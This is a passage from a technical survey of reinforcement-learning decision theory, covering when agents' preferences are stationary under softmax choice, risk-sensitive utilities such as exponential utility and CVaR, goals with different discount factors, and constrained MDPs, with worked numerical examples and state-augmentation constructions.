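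Consistency is weaker than independence because it allows mixing to turn a strict preference into indifference. For example, suppose an agent ranks risk-free plans by expected utility, but once there is any chance of disaster, it cares only about the size of that chance. It prefers a safe outcome worth 10 to one worth 5, but becomes indifferent if we mix each with a 1% chance of disaster. No expected reward can represent this ranking, but optimal policies exist. An agent that follows Safety First still prefers the mixture with 10, so it satisfies independence and violates only continuity.

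The optimal policy in this theorem may use the entire history. Colaço Carr and colleagues also look for policies that use only a summary of it, such as the last few observations. Such a policy can be optimal if and only if, for each summary and time, some action is optimal after every history of that length with that summary. This is true if two conditions hold:

- The current summary and action determine the probabilities of the next observation and, together with that observation, the next summary.
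- The ranking is consistent and depends only on how often the agent takes each action with each summary, where steps may have different weights.

The resulting policy may still depend on the time, because the number of steps is fixed.

### Valuing the choice itself

Many reinforcement-learning programs choose actions at random but favour better ones. The usual rule is the *softmax* or Boltzmann policy, under which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then continuing, and a larger β makes the agent favour the best action more strongly. The corresponding value of a state is

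V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a)).

This equals the expected Q-value plus 1/β times the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how random it is. If two actions are worth 10 each and β = 1, the state is worth 10 + log 2, or about 10.69. Independence would require a coin toss between them to be worth exactly 10.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, reconciles the two by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. Expected utility and dynamic consistency still lead to a reward R(s, a) and a discount γ(s, a) for deterministic plans. Separate axioms then determine how the agent chooses:

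- *Policy IIA* (independence of irrelevant alternatives). The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values.
- *Value IIA.* An action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- *Monotonicity.* Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never lowers the value of the state.

With at least three actions, these axioms imply the softmax policy and the formula for V. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their Q-values differ by d. Comparing three actions in pairs gives ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so the policy must be softmax.

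Next, consider adding the actions one at a time. The final value must be the same in any order, and Pitis shows that this is possible only if removing an action with probability p lowers the value by −(1/β) log(1 − p). Adding up these contributions gives the formula for V. Pitis then assumes that the reward and discount found for deterministic plans also apply when the next state has this value, so that

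Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a)E[V(s′)].

This is the *soft Bellman equation*. If all discounts are at most some number below 1, the equation has exactly one solution for each β. The policy depends only on the current state, as in an ordinary MDP, but gives every action a positive probability.

The argument depends heavily on Value IIA, which Pitis acknowledges is a strong assumption. It also assumes that being able to choose is valuable in itself. Adding an exact copy of an action raises the value of a state, although it gives the agent nothing new to do. Copies also distort the policy. In one of Pitis's examples, a language model chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. Grouping similar actions and choosing between groups first can correct this, but it gives up Policy IIA across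 groups.

Random choice can also leave the soft Bellman equation with no finite solution when discounts exceed 1. Suppose there is one state with two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, and the risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. Always choosing the safe action is worth 20, and taking the risky action once first is worth −25 + 2 · 20 = 15. But if the state were worth more than 25, the risky action would be worth more than the state itself. With β below about 0.38, the entropy bonus pushes the estimated value past 25, after which it grows without limit. Horizon continuity excludes this process, because always taking the risky action would have a utility of −∞.

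## Objectives under which the past or the time matters

With discounted reward, the agent's ranking of plans does not depend on the past, because the agent discounts its rewards at one constant rate, adds them up and takes the expectation of the sum. Many common objectives break one of these conditions. A risk-averse agent does not simply take an expectation, and an agent with several goals may discount each at its own rate. An agent that must keep an expected cost under a limit cannot rank plans by reward alone. In each case, conditional evaluation can be used to check whether the ranking depends on anything besides the current state.

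### Exponential utility

A risk-averse agent prefers a sure reward to a gamble with the same mean. The most common model of this in MDPs applies the utility function u(x) = −e^(−λx) to the total discounted reward, where a larger λ > 0 means stronger risk aversion. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, trace the approach to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. The utilities are easier to interpret as certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a random reward Z is the sure reward that the agent likes exactly as much,

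−(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λZ)].

For small λ, this is close to the mean of Z minus λ/2 times its variance.

Suppose the agent has gone through a history y of length t and has received a discounted reward of C(y). Let Z be the discounted reward from now on, counted as if the process began now. The conditional expected utility is

−E[e^(−λ(C(y) + γ^t Z))] = −e^(−λC(y)) · E[e^(−λγ^t Z)].

The factor e^(−λC(y)) is positive and the same for every policy, so past reward does not affect the ranking. But the agent now ranks policies as if its risk aversion were λγ^t instead of λ, so the ranking depends on the time.

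For example, let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and suppose the agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2.5. The table gives the gamble's certainty equivalent at the time of the choice.

| Time of the choice | Risk aversion λγ^t | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.61 | Sure reward |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | Sure reward |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.06 | Gamble |
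| 3 | 0.125 | 1.15 | Gamble |

A later gamble has smaller stakes when evaluated from time 0, and the agent is almost risk neutral about small stakes. The certainty equivalent therefore approaches the gamble's mean of 1.25. An agent that restarted the evaluation at each step would always take the sure reward.

The machine owner's choices can change in the same way. At γ = 0.9, running a Worn machine forever is worth exactly 40, while the repair policy is worth 43.1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. An owner with λ = 0.2 runs a Worn machine at first, because the benefit of repairing is too uncertain. After about 13 steps, when λγ^t has fallen to roughly 0.05, the owner starts to repair.

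Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, showed that optimal policies exist for this objective in finite processes but are not necessarily stationary. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through one of Jaquette's examples, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. At every second step, the agent chooses between two gambles:

- Gamble f is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, so its mean is 2.
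- Gamble g is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 1.4.

A risk-neutral agent always chooses f. With exponential utility, g is better when λγ^t is above 0.456. Since λγ^t is 1 at time 0 and 0.25 at time 2, the optimal policy is to choose g once and f from then on. Its certainty equivalent is 1.64, compared with 1.53 for always choosing g and 1.21 for always choosing f.

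An agent that restarts the evaluation at each choice also plans to choose g once and then f. But it makes the same plan again two steps later, so it chooses g every time. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz therefore call the optimal policy not time-consistent, meaning that it does not remain optimal when the agent solves the problem again later. An agent that keeps its original objective has no such conflict, so it is dynamically consistent, although its preferences are not stationary.

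In a finite process, the agent can eventually settle on a stationary policy. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, prove this by examining what happens as the risk aversion approaches 0:

1. For any two stationary policies and any starting state, the difference in expected utility is an analytic function of λ, meaning that a power series represents it near each point. Unless it is zero everywhere, it has only finitely many zeros in any bounded interval.
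2. There are finitely many stationary policies and states. On some interval next to 0, the order of the policies therefore stays the same, and one of them is best from every state.
3. On a possibly smaller interval, no change to the first action improves this policy. It is then also at least as good as every policy that varies with time.
4. As t grows, λγ^t enters this interval and stays there.

Bäuerle and colleagues wrote a new proof because an inequality in the original proof was false as stated. The result does not extend to infinitely many states, where an agent may never be able to settle on one stationary policy.

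The switch usually comes soon because λγ^t shrinks exponentially. In the first example, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 delays the switch from the sure reward to the gamble only from time 2 to time 12. The time-dependence still makes these problems harder to solve. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods typically convert them into risk-neutral problems with a continuous state and then approximate the solution.

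### Exponential utility without discounting

If γ = 1, the agent's risk aversion stays at λ, so its preferences are stationary. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) prove that a stationary policy maximises the certainty equivalent of total reward in transient processes, which are sure to end. Their result allows both positive and negative rewards. They suggest that total reward may be a better criterion than discounted reward for many risk-averse applications.

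If we replace the discount with a chance that the process ends at each step, a risk-averse agent therefore has stationary preferences, although it may rank policies differently than it would with discounting. However, the certainty equivalent may not be finite. Suppose that each step costs 1 and is followed by a 0.1 probability that the process ends. The expected cost is 10, but the certainty equivalent is −∞ if λ is at least ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, because the disutility then grows with the number of steps at least as fast as the probability of lasting that many steps shrinks.

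Su and colleagues also cover entropic value at risk, which evaluates a policy at the most favourable λ after subtracting a penalty that shrinks as λ grows. Once the agent has chosen λ, the problem is an ordinary one with exponential utility, so a stationary policy is again optimal. But the best λ can depend on the starting state, so an agent that restarted the evaluation from a new state could choose a different λ and abandon its policy, even though that policy is stationary.

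An average-reward version divides the certainty equivalent of the total over n steps by n and lets n grow. As with the ordinary gain, a finite past makes no difference. But Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that the result can depend on states that the process eventually leaves for good. Suppose a state costs 3 per step, and after each step the agent moves with probability 1/2 to a cost-free state and stays there. The ordinary average cost is 0. With λ = 1, the risk-sensitive average cost is 3 − ln 2, or about 2.31, because the cases in which the agent has not yet left dominate the expectation, even though they become ever less likely.

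### Applying risk aversion at every step

Another way to obtain stationary preferences is to apply the certainty equivalent separately at each step. The value of a state is then

V(s) = max_a [R(s, a) − (γ/λ) ln Σ T(s′ | s, a) e^(−λV(s′))].

This equation has the same form as the Bellman optimality equation, with a certainty equivalent in place of the expected next value. Neither the time nor the past appears in it. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that this approach guarantees an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic.

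But this is a different objective. In Jaquette's example, the step-by-step agent chooses g every time, and the value is 1.40. The reward of 4 from gamble f is a reward of 8 received one step later and discounted by half. The agent applies its full risk aversion to the uncertain 8 before discounting it, no matter how late it makes the choice. An agent that cares about the risk to its total discounted reward would not do this. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz find a risk measure applied to the total somewhat easier to interpret.

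### Discounting and risk neutrality

Alexander and Sobel (2024) conclude that preferences can be consistent with discounting without being risk neutral. They derive discounting from four axioms, the most important of which they call *decomposition*. The resulting utility is a linear function followed by a weakly monotonic one, which preserves order but can be flat in places. The utility can be linear, which makes the agent risk neutral, if and only if the converse of decomposition also holds.

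This limits risk aversion, because a weakly monotonic function can turn a preference into indifference but cannot reverse it. Since a linear function gives opposite values to the two sides of a bet, an agent of this kind must consider at least one side no worse than not betting. An agent with exponential utility strictly rejects both sides of a bet on a fair coin, so it must violate at least one of the four axioms.

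### Other utility functions

With a general utility function u, the conditional expected utility after a history is E[u(C(y) + γ^t Z)]. We can work out which functions make C(y) irrelevant. Adding a past reward c must not change the ranking of lotteries over the future reward x, so u(c + x) has to be a positive affine transformation of u(x):

u(c + x) = a(c) + b(c)u(x).

If u is smooth and increasing, differentiating with respect to x gives u′(c + x) = b(c)u′(x). Differentiating again and dividing the result by this equation shows that −u″/u′ has the same value at c + x as at x. This ratio is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, the standard measure of risk aversion at a given level of wealth. If it is 0 everywhere, u is linear, and if it is some other constant λ, u is exponential. For every other smooth increasing utility function, past reward can change the agent's choice, as it did for the agent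 with logarithmic utility who took the gamble only after receiving $400.

Exponential utility does not always give stationary preferences when rewards are discounted, because the factor γ^t makes risk aversion depend on the time t. Linear utility is therefore the only smooth increasing utility of discounted reward that gives stationary preferences in every process.

### Average of the worst outcomes

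For rewards, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the agent tries to maximise it. Suppose α = 1/2 and there is no discounting. The agent first receives 0 or 6 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 9. For comparison, the table lists four equally likely totals for each plan.

| Choice after receiving 0 | Choice after receiving 6 | Totals | Average of the worst half |
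|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | Sure 4 | 4, 4, 10, 10 | 4 |
| Gamble | Sure 4 | 0, 9, 10, 10 | 4.5 |
| Sure 4 | Gamble | 4, 4, 6, 15 | 4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 9, 6, 15 | 3 |

The best plan is to gamble after receiving 0 but not after receiving 6. The agent faces the same options in both cases, so a state that described only those options would leave out the amount already received, which matters to the agent.

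A formula that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give for CVaR explains the difference. For a random total X, the average of the worst fraction α is the highest value, over all numbers η, of

η − E[max(η − X, 0)]/α.

η acts as a target, and the agent loses utility only to the extent that it falls short. For the best plan in the table, η = 9 attains the maximum. With this target fixed, an agent that has received 0 falls short by 5 if it takes the sure 4 and by an average of 4.5 if it gambles. An agent that has received 6 reaches the target if it takes the sure 4 but falls short by an average of 1.5 if it gambles.

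If the agent restarted the evaluation at the second stage, it would compare 4 with the worst half of the gamble, which is 0, and always take the sure 4. Its overall CVaR would then be 4 instead of 4.5. Applying CVaR step by step also gives 4. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state that without discounting, applying a risk measure step by step is equivalent to applying it to the total, for all the risk measures they consider. That is true for exponential utility, but this example shows that it is false for CVaR.

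For these objectives, the agent generally has to know both its past reward and the time. Bäuerle and Rieder show in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that such problems can be solved by reformulating them as ordinary MDPs with a larger state.

Quantiles are another alternative to expectations. Weng (2012), in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, studies processes where we can rank the rewards from worst to best but cannot assign numbers to them. The agent counts how often each reward occurs, with discounting, and compares policies by a quantile of the resulting distribution, such as the median. Weng proves that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for each initial state, but which policies are optimal depends on that state.

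The past can matter a lot under this criterion. Suppose the process is deterministic, γ = 0.9, and each of the first seven rewards is the worst possible. They account for 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, of the total weight, so the median is the worst reward whatever happens next. An agent that kept its original objective would then be indifferent between all its remaining options.

### Work and play

An agent that is risk neutral can still have preferences that depend on the time if it combines goals with different discount factors. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis gives an example in which an agent chooses at every step between work and play. Playing gives a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. Working gives a reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the discounted values of the two goals, so playing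 for n steps and then working forever is worth

(1 − 0.5^n) + 3 · 0.9^n.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the agent restarts the evaluation at every step, it faces the same table each time and again decides to play once before working. It therefore plays forever and gets 1.00. Pitis calls this the "Procrastinator's Peril".

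Conditional evaluation avoids this outcome. After t steps, the rewards already received add a constant, and the remaining value of a plan is

0.5^t · (value of future play) + 0.9^t · (value of future work).

Both goals start with a weight of 1. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9, and the weight of work relative to play keeps growing by a factor of 1.8 per step. At time 0, playing contributes 0.5 and working contributes 0.3. At time 1, playing contributes 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 and working contributes 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts to work, as it planned. The agent's ranking at time 0 differs from its ranking at time 1, even though there is only one state.

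### Stationary policies under several discount factors

*Markov decision models with weighted discounted criteria* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1994) studies objectives that are sums of discounted rewards with different discount factors. It shows that stationary policies, even randomized ones, may all fall short of the optimum by more than some fixed amount. In the work-and-play example, an agent that plays with probability p at every step gets p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, so no stationary policy is worth more than 3.00, which is 0.20 less than the best plan is worth.

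Feinberg and Shwartz prove that when there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends only on the state and the time and becomes stationary after a certain point. They also give an algorithm for computing such a policy. In the example, the policy becomes stationary after one step because the goal with the higher discount factor outweighs the other from then on.

### The impossibility theorem

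Pitis shows that the conflict between work and play is an instance of a general problem. Suppose we want to combine the preferences of several individuals, or several goals of one individual. Each satisfies the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency, so each has its own rewards and discounts. The combined preference should satisfy the same axioms, together with three further conditions:

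- *Pareto indifference.* If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference.
- *Sensitivity.* Every individual's preferences can make a difference to the result.
- *Unrestricted domain.* The method works for all individual preferences that satisfy the axioms, including those with different discounts.

Pitis proves that no combined preference can meet all these conditions if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. With two individuals, the argument is as follows:

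1. By a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, Pareto indifference and expected utility imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the same for all prospects.
2. Take two ways of continuing after an action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between their values for the two individuals, just after the action. Before the action, these differences are γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂, so the combined difference is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
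3. The combined preference is also dynamically consistent, so it has a discount of its own, γ_c. The combined difference before the action must therefore also equal γ_c(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).
4. Choose two continuations between which the first individual is indifferent but the second is not. Then D₁ = 0, so γ₂ = γ_c. Exchanging the roles of the individuals gives γ₁ = γ_c. Both individuals must therefore have the same discount, which contradicts unrestricted domain.

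History does not appear in any of the conditions. As Pitis points out, the assumption of stationary preferences enters through the prospects, which leave out the past, so the weights in step 1 must be the same after every history.

The problem can be solved by letting the weights depend on the history. After each action, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount for the action, which is the same adjustment as in conditional evaluation in the work-and-play example. If the discounts vary with states and actions, the weights depend on the agent's whole path and not just on the time. If all the goals have the same discounts, the ratios between the weights stay fixed and the combined preference can be stationary.

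The theorem applies whenever one agent serves people who differ in patience. Pitis's example is a household robot that works for a couple, Alice and Bob, who may discount the future at different rates. The robot can evaluate its options afresh at every step and risk abandoning its plans, or it can give more and more weight to the more patient of the two.

### How long an old objective should count

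Conditional evaluation prevents procrastination, but it makes the preferences at time 0 determine everything that follows. Pitis considers this a strong argument against relying on dynamic consistency over long horizons, especially if each step represents a new generation. Later generations may have no reason to act on their ancestors' preferences.

One way to treat all times equally is to maximise the average value over the states that a stationary policy visits in the long run. In the example, this leads the agent to work forever, for a value of 3.00. But playing once at the start would raise the first generation's value to 3.20 without making any later generation worse off.

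Pitis proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*, which lets the influence of past preferences fade. At each step, the new weights are a mixture of those from conditional evaluation, with share η, and the original ones, with share 1 − η. Restarted evaluation corresponds to η = 0 and conditional evaluation to η = 1. If we measure the weights relative to that of work, the result in the example depends on η as follows:

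- If η is at most 0.6, the agent plays forever.
- If η is between 0.6 and 0.9, it plays at least twice before it starts to work. At η = 0.8, it plays twice.
- If η is above 0.9, it plays once and then works forever.

The agent can also follow its original plan for N steps before re-evaluating, so it plays once every N steps. Both methods give up some dynamic consistency so that later preferences count.

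### Hyperbolic discounting

Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so it can describe people who are impatient about the present but patient about the distant future.

Suppose k = 1 and the agent can take a reward of 10 at one step or wait for 15 at the next. If the choice is immediate, the rewards are worth 10 and 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. If the choice is ten steps away, they are worth 10/11 = 0.91 and 15/12 = 1.25, so it plans to wait. At step 10, like the group with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, it must either restart the evaluation and take the 10 or keep its original weights and wait.

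This is another case of combining several discount factors. For k = 1, the hyperbolic weight is the average of γ^t over all discount factors between 0 and 1, because

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t).

Under conditional evaluation, each discount factor γ has a weight proportional to γ^t after t steps, so the larger ones count for more over time. The effective discount between steps t and t + 1 is (t + 1)/(t + 2), which is 1/2 at time 0 and 11/12 at time 10. With finitely many discount factors, the largest one eventually dominates. Here there is no largest one below 1, so the effective discount keeps rising towards 1. The weights on rewards also add up to infinity, so a constant positive reward received forever has infinite value.

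### Limits on expected cost

In a *constrained* MDP, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost within a limit. Suppose the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and acts once. The safe action has cost 0 and reward 0. The risky action has cost 1 and a reward of 10 in A or 4 in B. The expected cost may not exceed 0.5.

The best plan takes the risky action in A and the safe one in B, which uses the whole allowance of 0.5 and gains 5 on average. If the agent solves the problem again after reaching A or B, it has a new allowance of 0.5, so it takes the risky action with probability 1/2 in either state. Its average gain is then only 3.5, at the same expected cost.

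The best policy depends on the initial distribution, as the table shows.

| Probability of starting in A | Probability of taking the risk in A | Probability of taking the risk in B | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.375 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | – | 5 |

In an ordinary MDP, the agent can choose the best action in each state separately. Here, whether it may take a risk in B depends on how much of the allowance it would have used in A, even though it never reaches A. To evaluate its options in B, the agent needs to know how likely A was and what it would have done there.

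The objective has this property because it violates the independence axiom, as does Hamidi and Deacon's example of an animal that limits its overall risk. If the agent starts in B, the risky action breaks the limit, so the safe action is better. But choosing either action with equal probability has an expected cost of 0.5 and gains 2, so it is better than taking the safe action for certain, which independence rules out. The objective also violates continuity, because if a plan uses the whole allowance, adding even a tiny chance of following a costlier plan breaks the limit.

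One could instead have the agent maximise an ordinary reward, the gain minus a fixed penalty for each unit of cost, which makes its preferences stationary. With equally likely starting states, any penalty between 4 and 10 makes the risky action worthwhile in A and not in B. But the right penalty depends on the initial distribution. If the agent always starts in B, the penalty has to be 4, which makes the agent indifferent between the two actions. The penalty alone then does not make the agent take the risk exactly half the time, so it still has to know the limit.

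### Strict priorities

A lexicographic objective makes cost the first priority and uses gain only to break ties. In the example, the agent always chooses the safe action, in both A and B, and so gives up the average gain of 5. It can make this choice in each state separately, without knowing the initial distribution, and its preferences are stationary. Shakerinava and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that constrained objectives violate both independence and continuity, whereas lexicographic ones violate only continuity. Independence lets an agent ignore what it would have done in states it did not reach.

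The two kinds of objective agree when the limit is 0 and the agent can meet it. Costs cannot be negative in this example, so an expected cost of 0 requires a cost of 0 in every possible case, and the agent cannot offset a higher cost in one state with a lower cost in another. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a target beyond an unsafe region. The agent goes around the region if the limit is 0 or safety has strict priority, but takes a shorter path through part of it if the limit is positive or risk carries a fixed penalty.

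## Restoring stationary preferences by enlarging the state

The owner who promised to pay for at most one repair ranks the options for a Worn machine differently before and after that repair. If the state also records whether a repair has happened, "Worn before a repair" and "Worn after a repair" become different states, and the owner can rank the options differently in each and still have stationary preferences. Pitis gives a general method for constructing such states from an agent's preferences.

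### Grouping histories

The construction starts with *historical prospects*, which are pairs (y, Π) of a history and a policy to follow from its last state. Two histories y and y′ are equivalent if

- they end in the same original state, and
- for all policies Π and Ω, the agent prefers Π to Ω after y exactly when it prefers Π to Ω after y′.

Each group of equivalent histories becomes one new state. Preferences over the new states are stationary almost by definition, since two histories lead to the same new state only if the agent ranks all continuations the same way after both.

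For the owner with the promise, this construction gives four states, because the machine is Good or Worn and a repair has or has not happened. This assumes that the owner objects to every later repair as much as to the second. For an owner who maximises discounted reward, histories that end in the same machine state are equivalent, so the construction gives the original two states. If the owner will scrap the machine at a fixed date, the construction separates histories by the number of steps left, which is the clock from the finite-horizon case.

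Pitis specifies the probabilities of the next original state, which are the same as before. To act in the new process, the agent also needs to know which group it enters. If it takes action a and arrives in z, its history becomes (y, a, z), and the group of this history must not depend on which member of the old group y was. Pitis does not prove this, but it follows if independence and dynamic consistency hold for historical prospects and z has positive probability:

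1. Suppose the agent prefers Π to Ω after (y, a, z). Take two plans at y that both begin with a and differ only if the next state is z, where one continues with Π and the other with Ω.
2. By independence and dynamic consistency, the agent prefers the first plan at y.
3. Since y′ is equivalent to y, the agent also prefers the first plan at y′.
4. By the same two axioms, it must then prefer Π to Ω after (y′, a, z).

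Pitis notes that there may be uncountably many new states even if the original state set is finite. This requires uncountably many actions, because finitely many states and actions produce only countably many finite histories. For example, if a saver in a single state sets aside any amount between 0 and 1 at each step, and the saver's attitude to risk depends on the total saved, then every possible total is a separate new state.

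### The whole history as the state

The simplest way to enlarge the state is to make it the entire history. No two histories then end in the same state, so the condition for stationary preferences holds trivially. Any preferences over historical prospects are therefore stationary for some choice of state, and the useful question is how small that state can be.

Using the whole history as the state is rarely practical. With two states and two actions, there are up to 2²¹, or about two million, histories of ten steps. The agent also never visits the same state twice, so it cannot learn from repeated visits.

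A smaller summary must, together with the original state, determine how the agent ranks all continuations. The agent must also be able to update the summary using only its previous value and the latest step. The table gives summaries that meet both requirements for several objectives.

| Objective | What the state adds | Update after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted reward | Nothing | – |
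| Expected total reward up to a deadline | Steps left | Subtract 1 |
| Exponential utility of discounted reward | Discount weight w | Multiply w by γ |
| General utility of total reward | Reward so far, c | Add the reward to c |
| General utility of discounted reward | c and w | Add w times the reward to c, and multiply w by γ |
| Goals with different discounts | One factor per goal | Multiply by the goal's discount, divided by a common discount |

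### Reward so far and the discount weight

For a general utility u of total discounted reward, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use states of the form (s, c, w), where c is the discounted reward so far and w = γ^t is the weight of the next reward. The process starts with c = 0 and w = 1. The best expected utility V satisfies

V(s, c, w) = max_a Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′, c + wR(s, a), γw).

This equation has no separate reward term because c already includes the reward. Every constant function therefore solves it, so Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also require V to lie between the utilities of the lowest and highest totals the agent could still reach. These bounds converge to u(c) as w shrinks, and only one solution lies between them. Value iteration converges to that solution from either bound.

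Some optimal policy is stationary in the enlarged state. For instance, the agent with logarithmic utility can take the sure payment when c = 0 and the gamble when c = 400. With exponential utility, the state does not need to include c. In Jaquette's example, the agent can follow the rule "choose g if w is above 0.456 and f otherwise", which produces the optimal sequence, g once and then f forever.

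Another approach turns the utility into rewards for individual steps. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) does this for costs over a finite horizon. In the equivalent version for rewards, a step that raises the total from x to x + r gets a reward of f(x + r) − f(x), where f is the utility function. These rewards add up to f(final total) − f(0), so the problem is an ordinary additive one in the enlarged state.

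We can apply this to the earlier CVaR example, in which the agent maximised the average of the worst half of its outcomes. It first received 0 or 6, then chose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 9. The best target was η = 9, which gives f(x) = 9 − 2 · max(9 − x, 0).

| Reward so far | f(reward so far) | Gain from the sure 4 | Average gain from the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 8 | 9 |
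| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The agent gambles after receiving 0 and takes the sure payment after receiving 6. The first payment raises f by 6 on average and the second by 7.5, so the plan is worth −9 + 6 + 7.5 = 4.5, as before. The agent must choose the target at the start and keep it. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz build the target into the state by starting c at −η instead of 0, so c measures how far the agent is above or below the target.

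With discounting, CVaR needs only one extra number, because multiplying all outcomes by a positive factor does not change their ranking. The agent can therefore express its distance from the target in current units and drop w. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is 40 below its target. After receiving 10, it is 30 below, which is 30/0.9 = 33.3 in the next step's units. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) calls such a rescaled total a "stock".

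The same shortcut fails for exponential utility, since scaling the rewards changes how risk averse the agent is. It also fails for hyperbolic discounting, because the discount factor for the next step depends on the time. Moghimi and colleagues therefore include both the stock and the time in the state. On Atari games, their time-dependent policies performed better than an earlier method that combined hyperbolic discounting with a stationary policy.

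### One factor for each goal

For goals with different discounts, the agent needs to know how much weight each goal has now. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* adds a factor k_i to the state for each goal i. It starts at 1, and after action a in state s the agent replaces it with

k_i · γ_i(s, a)/γ_c(s, a),

where γ_i is the goal's discount and γ_c is the discount of the combined preference. The goal's current weight is its initial weight times k_i.

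In the work-and-play example, let γ_c = 0.9. The factor for work stays at 1, and the factor for play, k, is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 at each step. Playing now contributes 0.5k and working contributes 0.3.

| Step | Factor for play, k | Playing | Working | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.3 | Play |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.3 | Work |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.154 | 0.3 | Work |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.086 | 0.3 | Work |

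Since k shrinks whichever action the agent takes, the agent only has to compare the current contributions. It plays if k is above 0.6 and works otherwise. This rule is stationary in the enlarged state, and its value is 0.5 + 0.9 · 3 = 3.20, the value of the best plan. An agent that solves the problem again at step 1 starts from k = 0.556 instead of 1, so it does not procrastinate.

A summary that supports optimal behaviour can be too small to make preferences stationary. The agent only has to remember whether it has already played to follow the best plan, but it needs k to rank all plans. Suppose it must play exactly once in the next two steps and work at all other times. Playing immediately leaves it 0.3 − 0.5k worse off than always working, and playing one step later leaves it 0.27 − 0.25k worse off. It prefers to play immediately if k is above 0.12, which is true up to step 3, and to play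 one step later from step 4 onwards.

The choice of γ_c does not affect what the agent does. With γ_c = 0.5, the factor for play stays at 1 and the factor for work grows by 1.8 per step. The value of working forever from step 1 is then 5.4 instead of 3, but the full plan is still worth 0.5 + 0.5 · 5.4 = 3.20. The choice does affect how values compare across different histories. Pitis suggests several ways to set γ_c, such as using the highest individual discount, but leaves open which is right.

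In this example, a clock would work equally well, but it is not enough when the weights depend on the agent's path. One factor per goal is enough in both cases.

### Haskell's preference-augmented state

In these examples, the modeller proposes a summary and checks that it works. Haskell derives the summary from preferences over pairs of a history and a consumption plan. Six axioms apply:

- *Weak order.* At each date, the agent can compare any two pairs, and its comparisons are transitive.
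- *Continuity.* Small changes in past or planned consumption do not abruptly reverse a strict preference.
- *Dynamic consistency.* This is the state-by-state version from the earlier comparison with Pitis.
- *Terminal compatibility.* At the last date, the ranking agrees with a given value for each complete history.
- *Compensated consumption monotonicity.* If two plans lead to equally good situations in every next state, the one with more consumption now is better.
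- *Weak separability.* The level of current consumption does not affect how the agent ranks risky futures, as long as their continuation utilities stay the same.

Haskell also assumes that for every risky future, some plan with the same current consumption gives an equally good future with the same utility in every next state. Together, these assumptions imply that the agent can evaluate a plan in the same two stages as in Haskell's history-independent models, except that both stages may depend on the history.

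To shrink the history, Haskell treats two histories of equal length as the same *preference-augmented state* if they meet three conditions:

1. They end in the same original state.
2. The agent evaluates every continuation plan as equally good after both.
3. They remain equivalent after every common next step, meaning the same consumption followed by the same next state.

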